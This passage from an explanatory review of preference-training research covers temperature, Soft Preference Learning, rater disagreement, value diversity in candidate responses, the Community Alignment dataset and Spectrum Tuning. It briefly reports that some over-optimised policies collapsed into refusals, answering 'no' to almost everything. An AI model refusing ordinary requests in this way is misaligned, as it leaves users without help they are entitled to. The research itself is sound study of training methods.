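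Applying temperature to each token can change which full answer is most likely. Suppose a model starts with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40%. After "Yes", it has two equally likely continuations, so each full answer has a probability of 30%. After "No", one continuation has a probability of 90% and ten others have 1% each. The most likely full answer therefore starts with "No", at 36%. A temperature of 2 on each token lowers it to 22%, below the two "Yes" answers at 28% each. A temperature of 2 on whole answers gives this "No" answer 26% and each "Yes" answer 24%, so the "No" answer remains the most likely.

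Bad text can still become more likely when the order is preserved. In the same example, the ten rare answers rise from 4% in total to 23% with token temperature, and to 27% with temperature on whole responses. The exact optimum of Soft Preference Learning could therefore contain a lot of nonsense at high settings, as the outputs of preference-matching RLHF did. In practice its text was more coherent, probably because Slocum and colleagues used a version of DPO, which starts from a fluent model and trains only on recorded pairs of mostly sensible responses.

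They first trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on HH-RLHF with β = 0.1, and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 new prompts. They then plotted three measures of quality against three of diversity. Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off than DPO with a raised token temperature in all nine combinations. In six of the nine, it beat every sampling method they tried, including those that discard unlikely tokens. When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, ordinary DPO kept reusing the same doctor's name. Raising the temperature to 1.4 produced more variety but many non-words. Soft Preference Learning with α/β = 2 also added variety but damaged the text much less.

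Variety should also help with problems that allow many attempts. If 60% of preferred solutions use one technique and 40% another, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 uses the second less than 2% of the time, even on a problem that only the second can solve. Slocum and colleagues trained another Mistral-7B model and gave it up to 128 attempts at each mathematics problem, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The table gives the percentage solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

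| Problems and attempts | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | Soft Preference Learning, α/β = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 1 attempt | 34.2 | 26.4 | 24.3 |
| Medium, 128 attempts | 85.3 | 80.2 | 81.1 |
| Hard, 1 attempt | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Hard, 128 attempts | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 |

More variety thus helped only on hard problems with many attempts, and only at some values of α/β. At α/β = 1.2, the score on hard problems with 128 attempts fell to 43.1%, below ordinary DPO. Counting a problem as solved if any attempt is correct also assumes that something can identify the correct answer, which a program can do in mathematics but not in most conversations. On multiple-choice tests, higher values of α/β made the model's probabilities match its accuracy better, and values slightly above 1 also improved accuracy a little.

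None of these experiments shows that the model represents views in proportion to how many people hold them. In theory, that requires α = 1, but Slocum and colleagues got their best results with much smaller values. At the setting used for the stories, α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the formula still turns an 80/20 split into 99.9% to 0.1%. This makes the minority's answer about a thousand times more frequent than under standard training, but still rare.

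### When disagreement is rater error

Amplifying the majority preference is sometimes the right choice. Suppose a question has one correct answer and each rater independently picks it 80% of the time. A policy that matches the ratings is wrong 20% of the time, while a policy trained at β = 0.1 is almost always right. Strong optimisation cancels out individual mistakes, as a majority vote does.

This objection has merit because preference data are noisy. Slocum and colleagues put the rate of disagreement between raters in HH-RLHF at 37%, and cite work attributing much of it to random error. They suggest this noise as one possible reason why quality dropped at large values of α. Xiao and colleagues want preference matching only for prompts where the answer depends on opinion or taste. If a single value of β or α is used for all prompts, a value low enough to correct errors about arithmetic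 will also suppress minority tastes in poetry.

Developers would need to know whether raters disagree because of error or taste, and single comparisons don't reveal this. Asking the same raters to repeat the same comparisons could help. If an 80/20 split comes from independent slips, a rater will repeat their earlier choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If it comes from settled tastes, they will repeat it every time. Two different raters agree 68% of the time in both cases, so rates of disagreement between raters, such as the 37% for HH-RLHF, can't separate error from taste.

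### Individual users of a well-matched policy

Even where the disagreement is real, matching the population's split does not give each user the answer they prefer. If 80% of users prefer one answer and 20% prefer another, a policy that matches this split chooses at random for each user. Users in the majority get their preferred answer 80% of the time and users in the minority get theirs 20% of the time, so on average 68% of answers suit the person who receives them. Always giving the majority's answer would raise this to 80%, but users in the minority would never get the answer they prefer.

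Proportional answers are more useful when someone wants to learn about a population. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether customers split 90/10 or 20/80. A model that always named the more popular dish would hide the size of the split. A random draw from other people's tastes would not help someone asking what to cook tonight.

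A user in the minority still benefits from a policy that can produce the less popular answer. If they keep asking for another response, they need five attempts on average to get it from the 80/20 policy, but about a million from the policy trained at β = 0.1. The system can reliably give them that answer on the first attempt only if it has some information about them.

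## Preferences that the training comparisons never brought out

Developers learn about people's tastes mainly from which responses people choose. If the responses shown all have some quality, or all lack it, developers can't tell from those choices whether people like it.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that affirms their faith and hopes it will bring them strength, while others would prefer a secular reply, perhaps a reminder that healing takes time. To learn what people prefer, a developer would normally sample a few replies from a model and ask people to pick one. If the model writes only secular replies, a devout rater and an atheist may well pick the same one, and the developer will not discover that they wanted different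 things.

### What a choice can reveal

Suppose each person's reward for a reply is its warmth plus w times its religious content, which is 1 for a religious reply and 0 for a secular one. A devout rater might have w = 3 and an atheist w = −3. Given two secular replies with warmth of 2 and 1, the Bradley-Terry formula with κ = 1 predicts that each rater will pick the warmer one 73% of the time. The difference between the two rewards doesn't depend on w, so every value of w fits choices between secular replies equally well, and no training method can recover w from those choices, no matter how many people take part.

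A pair that differs in religious content is far more informative. If the secular reply has a warmth of 2 and the religious one a warmth of 1, the devout rater picks the religious reply 88% of the time and the atheist picks it less than 2% of the time.

A reward model trained without such pairs will still score religious replies, but the scores will depend on accidents of training rather than on anyone's choices. Recruiting a more varied group of raters would not help if they all had to choose between the same kinds of reply. A developer might be able to guess w from a user's profile or earlier messages.

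### A survey of people and models

Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary model responses vary enough to reveal common differences in values. They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason, individual choice and openness to social change. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first and are associated with low trust and tolerance, to self-expression values, which emphasise personal autonomy, environmental protection, gender equality and a say in public decisions.

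The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each national sample was representative in age, gender, education and region. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, and each participant saw 20 of them in a local language. Each prompt came with four responses, one of which was the default answer from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers picked the other three by hand from answers the same model had written reflecting different values, usually one from each end of a value dimension and one balanced between them. For "Help me talk to my mom", the traditional answer advises respect and deference, while the secular-rational one treats the conversation as a problem to solve systematically.

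About 70% of the prompts concerned the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. For these prompts, a choice scored 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if it was balanced, and 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented. A person's preference score on each dimension was the average of their choices. In each of the five countries, the scores clustered around the balanced point, but a substantial share of people fell clearly on each side. The distributions were similar across countries, so adapting a model to each country would miss most of this variation.

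The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced response that participants had seen and judged which way it leaned. In English, nearly every model scored as secular-rational and self-expressive, but only 41% of people's preference scores fell in that range. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some shifted towards traditional and survival values.

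### How much weight the 41% can bear

To get the 59% figure, Zhang and colleagues took the lowest score that any model got on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The figure therefore does not mean that 59% of people disliked the models' answers. They also left out every case in which a participant chose the default Llama answer, because that answer usually counted as secular-rational or self-expressive and so gave participants two options on that side. Participants chose the default 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from random choice among four options. When they included these choices, people's scores shifted towards self-expression, but a significant share in each country still preferred survival values, and scores on the traditional dimension stayed balanced.

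The two sets of scores also measure slightly different things. A person who picked the balanced response got 0.5, but a model whose answer was slightly more secular than it would normally get 1. The method therefore pushes the models' scores towards the extremes, and may exaggerate their distance from people's scores.

Some of the responses differed in more than the values they expressed. When the question is which electronics to buy for a five-year-old niece, the traditional answer recommends art supplies, books or puzzles instead. When the question is how to do magic, the survival answer recommends learning spells for protection, while the balanced one suggests sleight of hand. People who rejected these answers may have wanted a direct reply to the question, whatever their values. Participants were also judging answers to somebody else's prompts, and might have had other priorities for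 their own.

The GPT-4o judge agreed with the researchers' labels on 80–84% of the hand-picked responses for the traditional dimension and 88–91% for the survival dimension, depending on the language. Errors at that rate could move a model's score but probably wouldn't put almost all the models' scores on the same side. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, which date from early 2025 or before, so the exact figure may no longer hold. The evidence that default answers leaned one way while people's preferences did not is stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage.

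### Training on ordinary candidates

A lack of variety in the candidates matters most if it stops a model from learning a preference that people really have. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this happens using prompts from PRISM, which they considered the most diverse open preference dataset. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers to talk to language models about their values and controversial subjects, and linked each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. The participants came from 75 countries, according to *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses the same data. They rated the opening responses of up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued with the model they had rated highest. All the later candidates in a conversation came from that model, so Zhang and colleagues used only the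 opening turns, where the responses came from 21 models.

GPT-4o's ratings replaced the human ones, and it consistently judged responses by a single value. To create training data for traditional values, for example, it picked the most traditional of the four responses to each prompt. It chose responses separately for each end of the two dimensions. A model should learn more easily from these choices than from those of real people, who disagree with each other and care about several things at once. If training still fails, the candidate responses are a likely cause.

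They tried four ways of teaching these preferences to two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters:

- **Prompting:** they put ten examples of prompts and preferred responses in the model's instructions, without changing the model itself.
- **Supervised fine-tuning:** they used the preferred responses as the demonstrations.
- **DPO:** after supervised fine-tuning, they paired each preferred response with the three rejected ones.
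- **Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO):** also after supervised fine-tuning, they used a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to a prompt, here four, and scores each one. It makes those above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

In GRPO, the judge scored the policy's own responses by comparing them with candidates from the dataset. The policy can therefore learn from responses outside the dataset, but only if it generates them. If all four responses in a group get the same score, each score equals the group average and the policy learns nothing from them.

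The researchers then measured how often the judge found more of the intended value in an adapted model's answers than in the original model's. A win rate of 50% means no overall change. With ordinary candidates, whether from one model or from PRISM's 21, win rates ranged from 40% to 68%, and most were within five points of 50%. Using 21 models helped with survival values, where fine-tuned models reached 60–65%, but made little difference for secular-rational values.

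### Asking for four different answers

Developers usually sample candidate responses independently, so each has the same chance of being secular, for example, regardless of the others. Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this with the single prompt "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes all four together, so it can make each one different from those before it.

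For the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", four independent samples from GPT-4o all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When GPT-4o wrote four responses together, one suggested spending five minutes on the task and another defended slowing down to enjoy a conversation.

Averaged over the models, 15% of sets of four independent samples on the survey prompts contained at least one traditional response, and 30% contained at least one survival-oriented response. With negatively correlated sampling, these figures rose to 60% and 53%, although the prompt named neither kind of value. Independent sampling would need much larger sets to reach similar coverage. If every prompt had the same chance of getting a traditional response, 15% coverage would imply that about 4% of individual responses were traditional, and it would take 23 independent samples to reach 60%.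 But some prompts may almost never get one, and extra samples would not help much with those.

The better coverage made the preferences easier to learn. The table gives win rates for DPO with the 8-billion-parameter model. The last column shows the results when Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote all the candidates in each set together.

| Value that the judge preferred | Independent samples from one model | PRISM's original responses from 21 models | Negatively correlated samples from one model |
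|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Negatively correlated samples gave the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. The exception was prompting the smaller model towards survival values, where these samples had a win rate of 42.8%, compared with 49.4% for PRISM's original responses. Zhang and colleagues describe the win rates after fine-tuning as "around 70-90%", but for secular-rational values they ranged from 55% to 70%.

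The GRPO comparison was not entirely even, because the researchers often set β to 0.4 for ordinary candidates and to 0.1 or 0.05 for negatively correlated ones. They did this to prevent severe over-optimisation with ordinary candidates, where policies trained towards traditional or survival values tended to collapse into refusals, and at low β some answered "no" to almost everything. A higher β tends to keep win rates closer to 50%, but negatively correlated candidates also had an advantage where β was the same. For traditional values in the smaller model, with β = 0.1, the win rate was 82.7% with negatively correlated samples and 51.2% with independent samples from one model.

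Some of the gain may come from wording, because several adapted models began their answers with phrases such as "From a scientific perspective", which could have made the intended value easier for the judge to recognise. When the researchers later collected human comparisons, they told the model to leave out such phrases. The judge was also less accurate here than in the survey for one of the two dimensions. It matched hand labels 78.3% of the time for survival and self-expression and 85.8% of the time for the other dimension.

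Using the same judge to choose the preferred responses and measure the results is a reasonable way to test whether a model can learn that judge's preferences, even if the judge sometimes misjudges a value. It doesn't show that people who hold traditional values would prefer the adapted model. Two dimensions are enough to show that ordinary candidates can fail to reveal important preferences, but they are weaker evidence that negatively correlated sampling reveals preferences in general, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Their prompt asks for diverse values, so it might not produce answers at different reading levels, and a teacher who needs an answer that a nine-year-old can follow might still find no suitable candidate.

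The method could also increase distortion, because it deliberately creates the kind of mismatch between the comparisons and the reference policy that Oko and colleagues linked to higher distortion. But the mismatch may be too small to matter much. If traditional responses rose from 4% to 20% of the candidates and nothing else changed, the ratio between the two frequencies would be 5, which has a natural logarithm of only 1.6.

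### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used this sampling method to collect comparisons from real people, and released them as Community Alignment. The dataset has 233,319 comparisons. In each, an annotator picked one of four responses. The 3,603 annotators came from the same five countries as the survey participants, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The 2025 version of *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reported almost 200,000 comparisons, before the researchers added a second round of collection aimed at groups that the first had under-represented.

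Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote all the candidates, four per turn. They came from negatively correlated sampling, except that one of the four in the first turn of each conversation was the model's default answer. The instructions told annotators to rely only on their own opinions and not to consider what the company might value, unlike the instructions for the InstructGPT contractors. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons, which can reveal a reason that the choice alone leaves unclear.

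The dataset also makes it easier to study disagreement. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, whereas PRISM has one person per prompt. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. If the same people choose traditional answers on many different prompts, they are more likely to be showing a stable preference than making careless mistakes.

The dataset still covers a limited range of people. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country, but not by education. Annotators had to read instructions and write explanations in English, so the dataset leaves out people who don't know the language. Many annotators over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. Because all the candidates came from one model, the dataset can also reveal only preferences that depend on differences this model can produce.

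Bhattacharjee and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on Community Alignment, later used the dataset to study sycophancy. Its annotators seemed to favour agreement less than the raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena did, partly because more of its pairs contained two equally agreeable responses, which cannot show whether someone prefers agreement. Such pairs made up 69.8% of Community Alignment, compared with 39.6% of HH-RLHF and 51.8% of Chatbot Arena. Among the remaining pairs, people chose the more agreeable response 52% of the time in Community Alignment and 59% of the time in each of the other two datasets, so the preference for agreement still looks weaker in Community Alignment.

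### When trained models write the next candidates

The lack of variety could get worse if a developer uses a trained model to write candidate answers for the next round of comparisons. Preference training makes minority answers less common, so fewer sets of candidates include them. The next reward model is then trained on less evidence that anybody wanted those answers.

Suppose 80% of people prefer response A and 20% prefer response B, and the first model gives each half the time. If it writes 1,000 sets of four candidates, about 875 will contain both responses. If the reward model learns the 80/20 split and the policy reaches its optimum at β = 0.5, the policy gives B about 6% of the time. If this policy writes the next 1,000 sets, only about 215 will contain both. If it also serves as the reference policy for another identical round of training, the new policy gives B about 0.4% of the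 time, and only about 15 sets in 1,000 will contain both. With β = 0.1, B would almost disappear after a single round. People who prefer B would then have to choose between versions of A, and their choices would look the same as everyone else's.

This example assumes ideal training and candidates drawn only from the latest model. Developers who keep old comparisons, or use candidates from several sources, would lose less information. Zhang and colleagues showed that the models' ordinary responses lacked variety and that this made preferences harder to learn, but they did not test a loop in which a model trained on one round of comparisons writes the candidates for another. Some policies lost variety in the repeated rounds that Wolf and colleagues simulated, but all the choices came from one gold model, so the simulation could not show whether a minority's preferences would disappear from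 the data.

Negatively correlated sampling could interrupt the loop, as long as the trained model can still write the less common answers when asked. The models in Zhang and colleagues' experiments often could, even though they were finished assistants whose default answers leaned strongly one way. The researchers conclude that the models retained knowledge of other values but did not express them by default.

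## What preference training keeps and what it loses

A model that still knows about other values after preference training can serve people who hold them, if their prompts can bring out that knowledge. Adapting to new preferences is a harder test than handling unfamiliar prompts. Researchers judge answers to new prompts by the same standard as before. To test new preferences, they state a preference in the prompt or show it through examples, then check whether the model's answers follow it. Preference training usually helps with new prompts, but the evidence on new preferences is much more mixed.

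### From Reddit posts to news articles

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, separated the stages of RLHF to see what each contributes. For summarisation, they trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, and fitted a reward model to about 64,000 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They compared the supervised model, the same model with best-of-16 sampling, and a policy trained with PPO at β = 0.05. For general instruction following, they used similar models from AlpacaFarm, a public research framework. GPT-4 judged each output against a reference answer.

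The summarisers were tested on unfamiliar prompts made from CNN and Daily Mail news articles. The instruction models were tested on AlpacaEval, which mixes prompts from public datasets, and on a harder set of requests with several steps that often build on each other. The PPO policy had a higher win rate than the supervised model on every set, familiar or not. Best-of-16 did better than PPO on summaries but worse on instructions.

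A model that is better at everything will also be better on new prompts, so these results don't show that RLHF generalises better. To test that, Kirk and colleagues measured the generalisation gap, the win rate on familiar kinds of prompt minus the win rate on new kinds. The gap was similar for all three methods on news articles and on AlpacaEval, and was much smaller for RLHF only on the multi-step requests. In the abstract, they claim that RLHF generalises better than supervised fine-tuning, but in the discussion they more fairly describe the results as mixed once they account for performance on familiar prompts.

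The reward model generalised well to news. It predicted 75.8% of human choices between Reddit summaries and 71.6% between news summaries, where people also agree less with each other. Best-of-16 sampling and the supervised model had the same generalisation gap, so their drop on news probably came from the supervised model's writing rather than the reward model's scores.

To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. RLHF made the summaries of a given post much more alike than supervised fine-tuning did, in both wording and meaning. A third measure, based on how often sentences imply or contradict each other, showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. Best-of-16 did not have this effect on wording or meaning, so using a reward model can't fully explain it. Early tests on the instruction models showed no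 meaningful differences in variety, perhaps because the measures suit short texts.

Raising the KL penalty lowered performance, as expected, but it also made the summaries of each post less varied. In theory, a larger penalty should keep the optimal policy closer to the supervised model, whose summaries were more varied, so the trained policies were probably not close to the optimum.

### Five preference methods under the same shift

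Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, repeated the Reddit-to-news test with newer models and more methods. They used PPO, GRPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. Like DPO, KTO and ORPO need no separate reward model. KTO learns from single responses labelled good or bad, while ORPO adds a preference term to supervised training and needs no reference policy. They started from pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and GPT-5-nano judged the summaries against human ones. The table gives win rates for Llama when all the training data came from Reddit.

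| Training | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |

DPO, GRPO and PPO scored within two points of each other on news, so the gaps between their Reddit and news scores differ because their Reddit scores differ. GRPO's gap is small mainly because it improved so little on Reddit. PPO's is negative because it made the Reddit summaries worse, which Karouzos and colleagues put down partly to unstable training. They conclude that DPO specialises too much in its training domain and that GRPO prevents this, but a developer who wanted news summaries would have little reason to prefer any of the three models, and one who wanted both Reddit and news summaries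 would choose DPO.

The study confirms that preference training can help a great deal on new prompts, but the gain depends on the model. With Llama, every method in the table raised the news win rate by at least 22 points over supervised fine-tuning. With OLMo, the supervised model won 39.0% of comparisons on news, and PPO and GRPO raised this only to 41.7% and 42.8%.

The generalisation gap also depends on the criteria the judge applies. Karouzos and colleagues trained models on answers from the Reddit forum AskEngineers and tested them on AskCulinary, where win rates did not seem to fall. Yet when a user asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, one model gave a long explanation of dripping fat, smoke and oven fires. A second judge, instructed to penalise the wrong kind of expertise, gave Llama models trained only on engineering answers a win rate three to four points lower.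 The cooking questions required a new criterion that the first judge had not applied.

A third test provides little evidence about whether learning to refuse cybercrime requests transfers to refusing violent ones, because Llama did not learn the first task well. After GRPO with a reward model trained on cybercrime data, it gave safe responses to only 43.9% of cybercrime requests.

### Variety lost before preference training

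In the study by Karouzos and colleagues, pseudo-labelling gave the highest win rates. In this method, a larger model writes a response to each prompt in the new domain, and training treats that response as better than the original one. Supervised fine-tuning on these responses raised Llama's win rate on news to 83.4%. Much of the benefit came from using examples from the new domain. With DPO, pseudo-labels for news articles gave a win rate of 78.5% on news, while pseudo-labels from the same larger model for Reddit posts gave 62.9%.

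The summaries also became very repetitive. Variety was measured on a scale where 0 means that all summaries of an article have the same meaning. It was 0.46 after supervised training on Reddit, 0.24 after DPO, and 0.07 to 0.08 after pseudo-labelling with the methods that train on a fixed set of pairs. PPO and GRPO, which train on the policy's own responses, kept it at 0.22 and 0.25. About 10% of the pseudo-labelled model's summaries followed a template beginning "The article discusses", compared with 10.5% of the teacher's and about 0.2% of human summaries. The judge received one summary at a time, so it could not penalise the repetition.

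In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), the same team looked for the stage at which variety disappears. They used the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers released a version after every stage of training. For each of 15 tasks, they measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The table shows the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

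| Line of models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think models lost 62% of the pretrained model's variety before preference training started, and their variety changed little afterwards. Their supervised examples came from only two other language models, while the Instruct models learned from a broader mixture. The Instruct line began from the supervised Think model and regained some of the lost variety, so the choice of examples seems to matter a great deal. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining kept 93% of the original variety. However, the reinforcement learning in the table used verifiable rewards, so the results don't show how a reward model fitted to human preferences would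 have affected variety.

Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers, and was worth losing. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. The losses were especially large where people reasonably disagree. On prompts from PRISM, the final Think model had lost 78% of the pretrained model's variety.

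### Eliciting a skill and overriding a default

A reader who needs one good summary may not care that the other 15 would have been similar. Narrow output is a bigger problem if the prompt can no longer move the model away from its default answer. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested this by separating two uses of examples in a prompt.

Examples in a prompt can elicit a skill that the model already has. A few English sentences with French translations can get a pretrained model to translate the next sentence, but they don't change what the correct translation is. Examples can also steer the model towards an answer it could not have learned in training. If a prompt contains one person's answers to 20 survey questions and asks for their answer to the next, the model has to adjust its prediction for people in general to fit that person. Sorensen and colleagues call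 only this second use in-context steerability.

Steering requires a model to keep several possibilities open until the prompt provides evidence for one of them. Suppose a user keeps picking the shorter of two answers, and each pick is four times as likely from someone who prefers short answers as from someone who does not. A model that initially assigns a 40% probability to the user preferring short answers should reach 98% after three picks. A model that starts at 1% should reach only 39%. Both models apply the same rule correctly to the same examples, but the second starts with a much stronger default.

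To test steering, Sorensen and colleagues built Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. In many tasks, the model predicts one person's responses, such as their survey answers, film ratings, judgments of whether a comment is hateful, or choices between chatbot replies. In others, it produces a new item of the same kind as the examples, such as a haiku, a baby name or a number drawn from a random distribution. Each task has a description, a series of outputs and, where necessary, an input for each output, such as the survey question.

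The researchers compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Qwen3 (14 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They put the description and some examples in the prompt, measured how well the model predicted the next output, and averaged the results over different numbers of examples. They tried three prompt formats for each instruction-tuned model and reported the best result, so an awkward format is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

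On tasks with a fixed set of answers, the instruction-tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 comparisons, significantly more accurate in 7, and not significantly different in 33. The paper gives the total as 76, but these figures add up to 75. The 76 is probably an error, since the paper also reports 75 comparisons of another measure on tasks of this kind.

The same procedure gave different results on eight datasets that test ordinary skills, such as reading comprehension and general knowledge. Instruction tuning raised accuracy in 8 of the 24 comparisons, made no significant difference in 13 and lowered it in 2. One comparison is missing from these counts. The instruction-tuned models could therefore still use examples to work out what task to do, but they had more trouble using them to predict a particular person's answers.

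Other evidence suggests that later training stages do not stop a model from reading its prompt. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well four public versions of OLMo-2-7B recall information from earlier in the prompt. The pretrained version failed 194 times out of 400, the supervised version 58, the version after DPO 49, and the final version, after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, 48. The test used a different model, and recalling a fact is easier than inferring someone's taste, but the result fits the idea that a strong default can outweigh information the model has taken in.

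### Accuracy and misplaced confidence

Accuracy measures only whether a model's top answer matches the person's. The loss also depends on how confident the model was. Here it is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's answer, so lower is better. By this measure, instruction tuning did far more damage. On tasks with fixed answers, the loss rose in all 50 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen. For Llama, it rose in 11 comparisons, fell in 3 and did not change significantly in 11.

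The table shows two of the tasks: predicting one person's answers in the World Values Survey, and predicting one person's choices between chatbot replies.

| Task and model | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, instruction-tuned | Loss, pretrained | Loss, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, Gemma | 42.1% | 40.4% | 1.50 | 4.10 |
| Survey, Qwen | 41.1% | 40.6% | 1.74 | 4.35 |
| Survey, Llama | 41.6% | 39.4% | 1.57 | 1.76 |
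| Chatbot replies, Gemma | 38.0% | 44.6% | 1.62 | 4.94 |
| Chatbot replies, Qwen | 52.0% | 46.3% | 1.47 | 4.39 |
| Chatbot replies, Llama | 36.0% | 39.5% | 1.76 | 1.77 |

On the survey, Gemma's accuracy slipped by less than two points, but its loss nearly tripled. A loss of 1.50 corresponds to giving the person's actual answer a probability of about 22%, and a loss of 4.10 to about 1.7%. (These are geometric averages, which a few very low probabilities can pull down a long way.)

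An invented example shows how two models with equal accuracy can have such different losses. Suppose each question has five possible answers, and both models pick the right one 40% of the time. The first gives its top answer a probability of 40% and each of the others 15%, for a loss of 1.50. The second gives its top answer 99.6% and each of the others 0.1%, for a loss of 4.15. The second model's loss is higher because, when it is wrong, it gives the right answer a probability of only 0.1%.

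A separate measure of calibration, which compares a model's probabilities with how often its answers are right, supports this explanation. Gemma's calibration error on the survey rose from 0.015 to 0.223 with instruction tuning, so much of the damage in this case is misplaced confidence. A higher sampling temperature might correct some of it by evening out the probabilities, but it could not restore any lost accuracy because the model's top answer would stay the same.

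The difference may hardly matter for a chatbot that always gives its top answer, but it matters more for an assistant that acts on a user's behalf. Sorensen and colleagues point out that such an assistant should go ahead when it is confident about what the user wants and ask when it isn't, which works only if its confidence reflects how likely it is to be right.

Gemma's accuracy on chatbot replies, by contrast, rose by 6.6 points. This task is close to what developers train chat assistants for, so the instruction-tuned model may have had a better idea of which replies people generally like. But its loss tripled here too, and Qwen's accuracy on the same task fell by 5.7 points. Llama's loss barely changed on either task, so instruction tuning does not always cause severe overconfidence.

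### Training a model to be steered

Sorensen and colleagues also used part of Spectrum Suite for training. Their method, Spectrum Tuning, starts from a pretrained model and works as follows:

1. Choose a task and collect its description and a set of outputs, with their inputs if it has any. One task might be a single person's answers to a survey.
2. Shuffle the outputs, so that their order carries no information.
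3. Join everything into one text, with the description first and the examples after it. Leave out the description 20% of the time.
4. Train the model to predict each output from everything before it. Descriptions and inputs do not count towards the loss, and neither does the first output if the description is missing.
5. Go through the data only once, to avoid memorising it.

The model learns from the first output to spread its probability over everything that fits the description, because it has no other information. It learns from later outputs to adjust as examples accumulate. In both cases, the expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Suppose 70% of people in some group answer yes. A model that gives yes a probability of q has an average loss of −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is lowest when q = 0.7. By contrast, if a reward model learned the same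 70/30 split, the optimal RLHF policy at β = 0.1 with a 50/50 reference policy would answer yes 99.98% of the time.

The researchers tested the method on data sources kept out of training. On tasks with fixed answers, the new models had a lower loss than their pretrained versions in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy changed much less, with 3 improvements, 2 declines and 10 ties. On free-text tasks, the new models matched the pretrained ones in 28 comparisons, did better in 4 and did worse in 1. The main improvement over pretraining was therefore in the probabilities the models assigned to answers. For Gemma on the World Values Survey, accuracy was 42.6% and the loss was 1.36.

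Spectrum Tuning also helped the models produce more varied answers. Each model responded 100 times to simple requests, such as naming a chemical element. Given only a description of the task, the Spectrum-Tuned Gemma gave an average of 40.5 different valid answers, compared with 6.2 for the better of the other two versions. The figures were 32.2 and 10.1 for Qwen, and 37.4 and 24.0 for Llama. When asked for a distribution of opinions or other outcomes, the Spectrum-Tuned models gave probabilities closer to the true distribution than the pretrained models did in 10 of 21 comparisons, and further from it in one.

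However, the new models are poor chat assistants. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, Gemma scored 53.8 after ordinary instruction tuning but only 5.9 after Spectrum Tuning. On a test of following precise instructions, it scored 0.81 after instruction tuning and 0.41 after Spectrum Tuning. The new models also try to follow any description and examples, including harmful ones, because the method includes no safety training. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that steerability and good chat answers might conflict so much that they require separate models.

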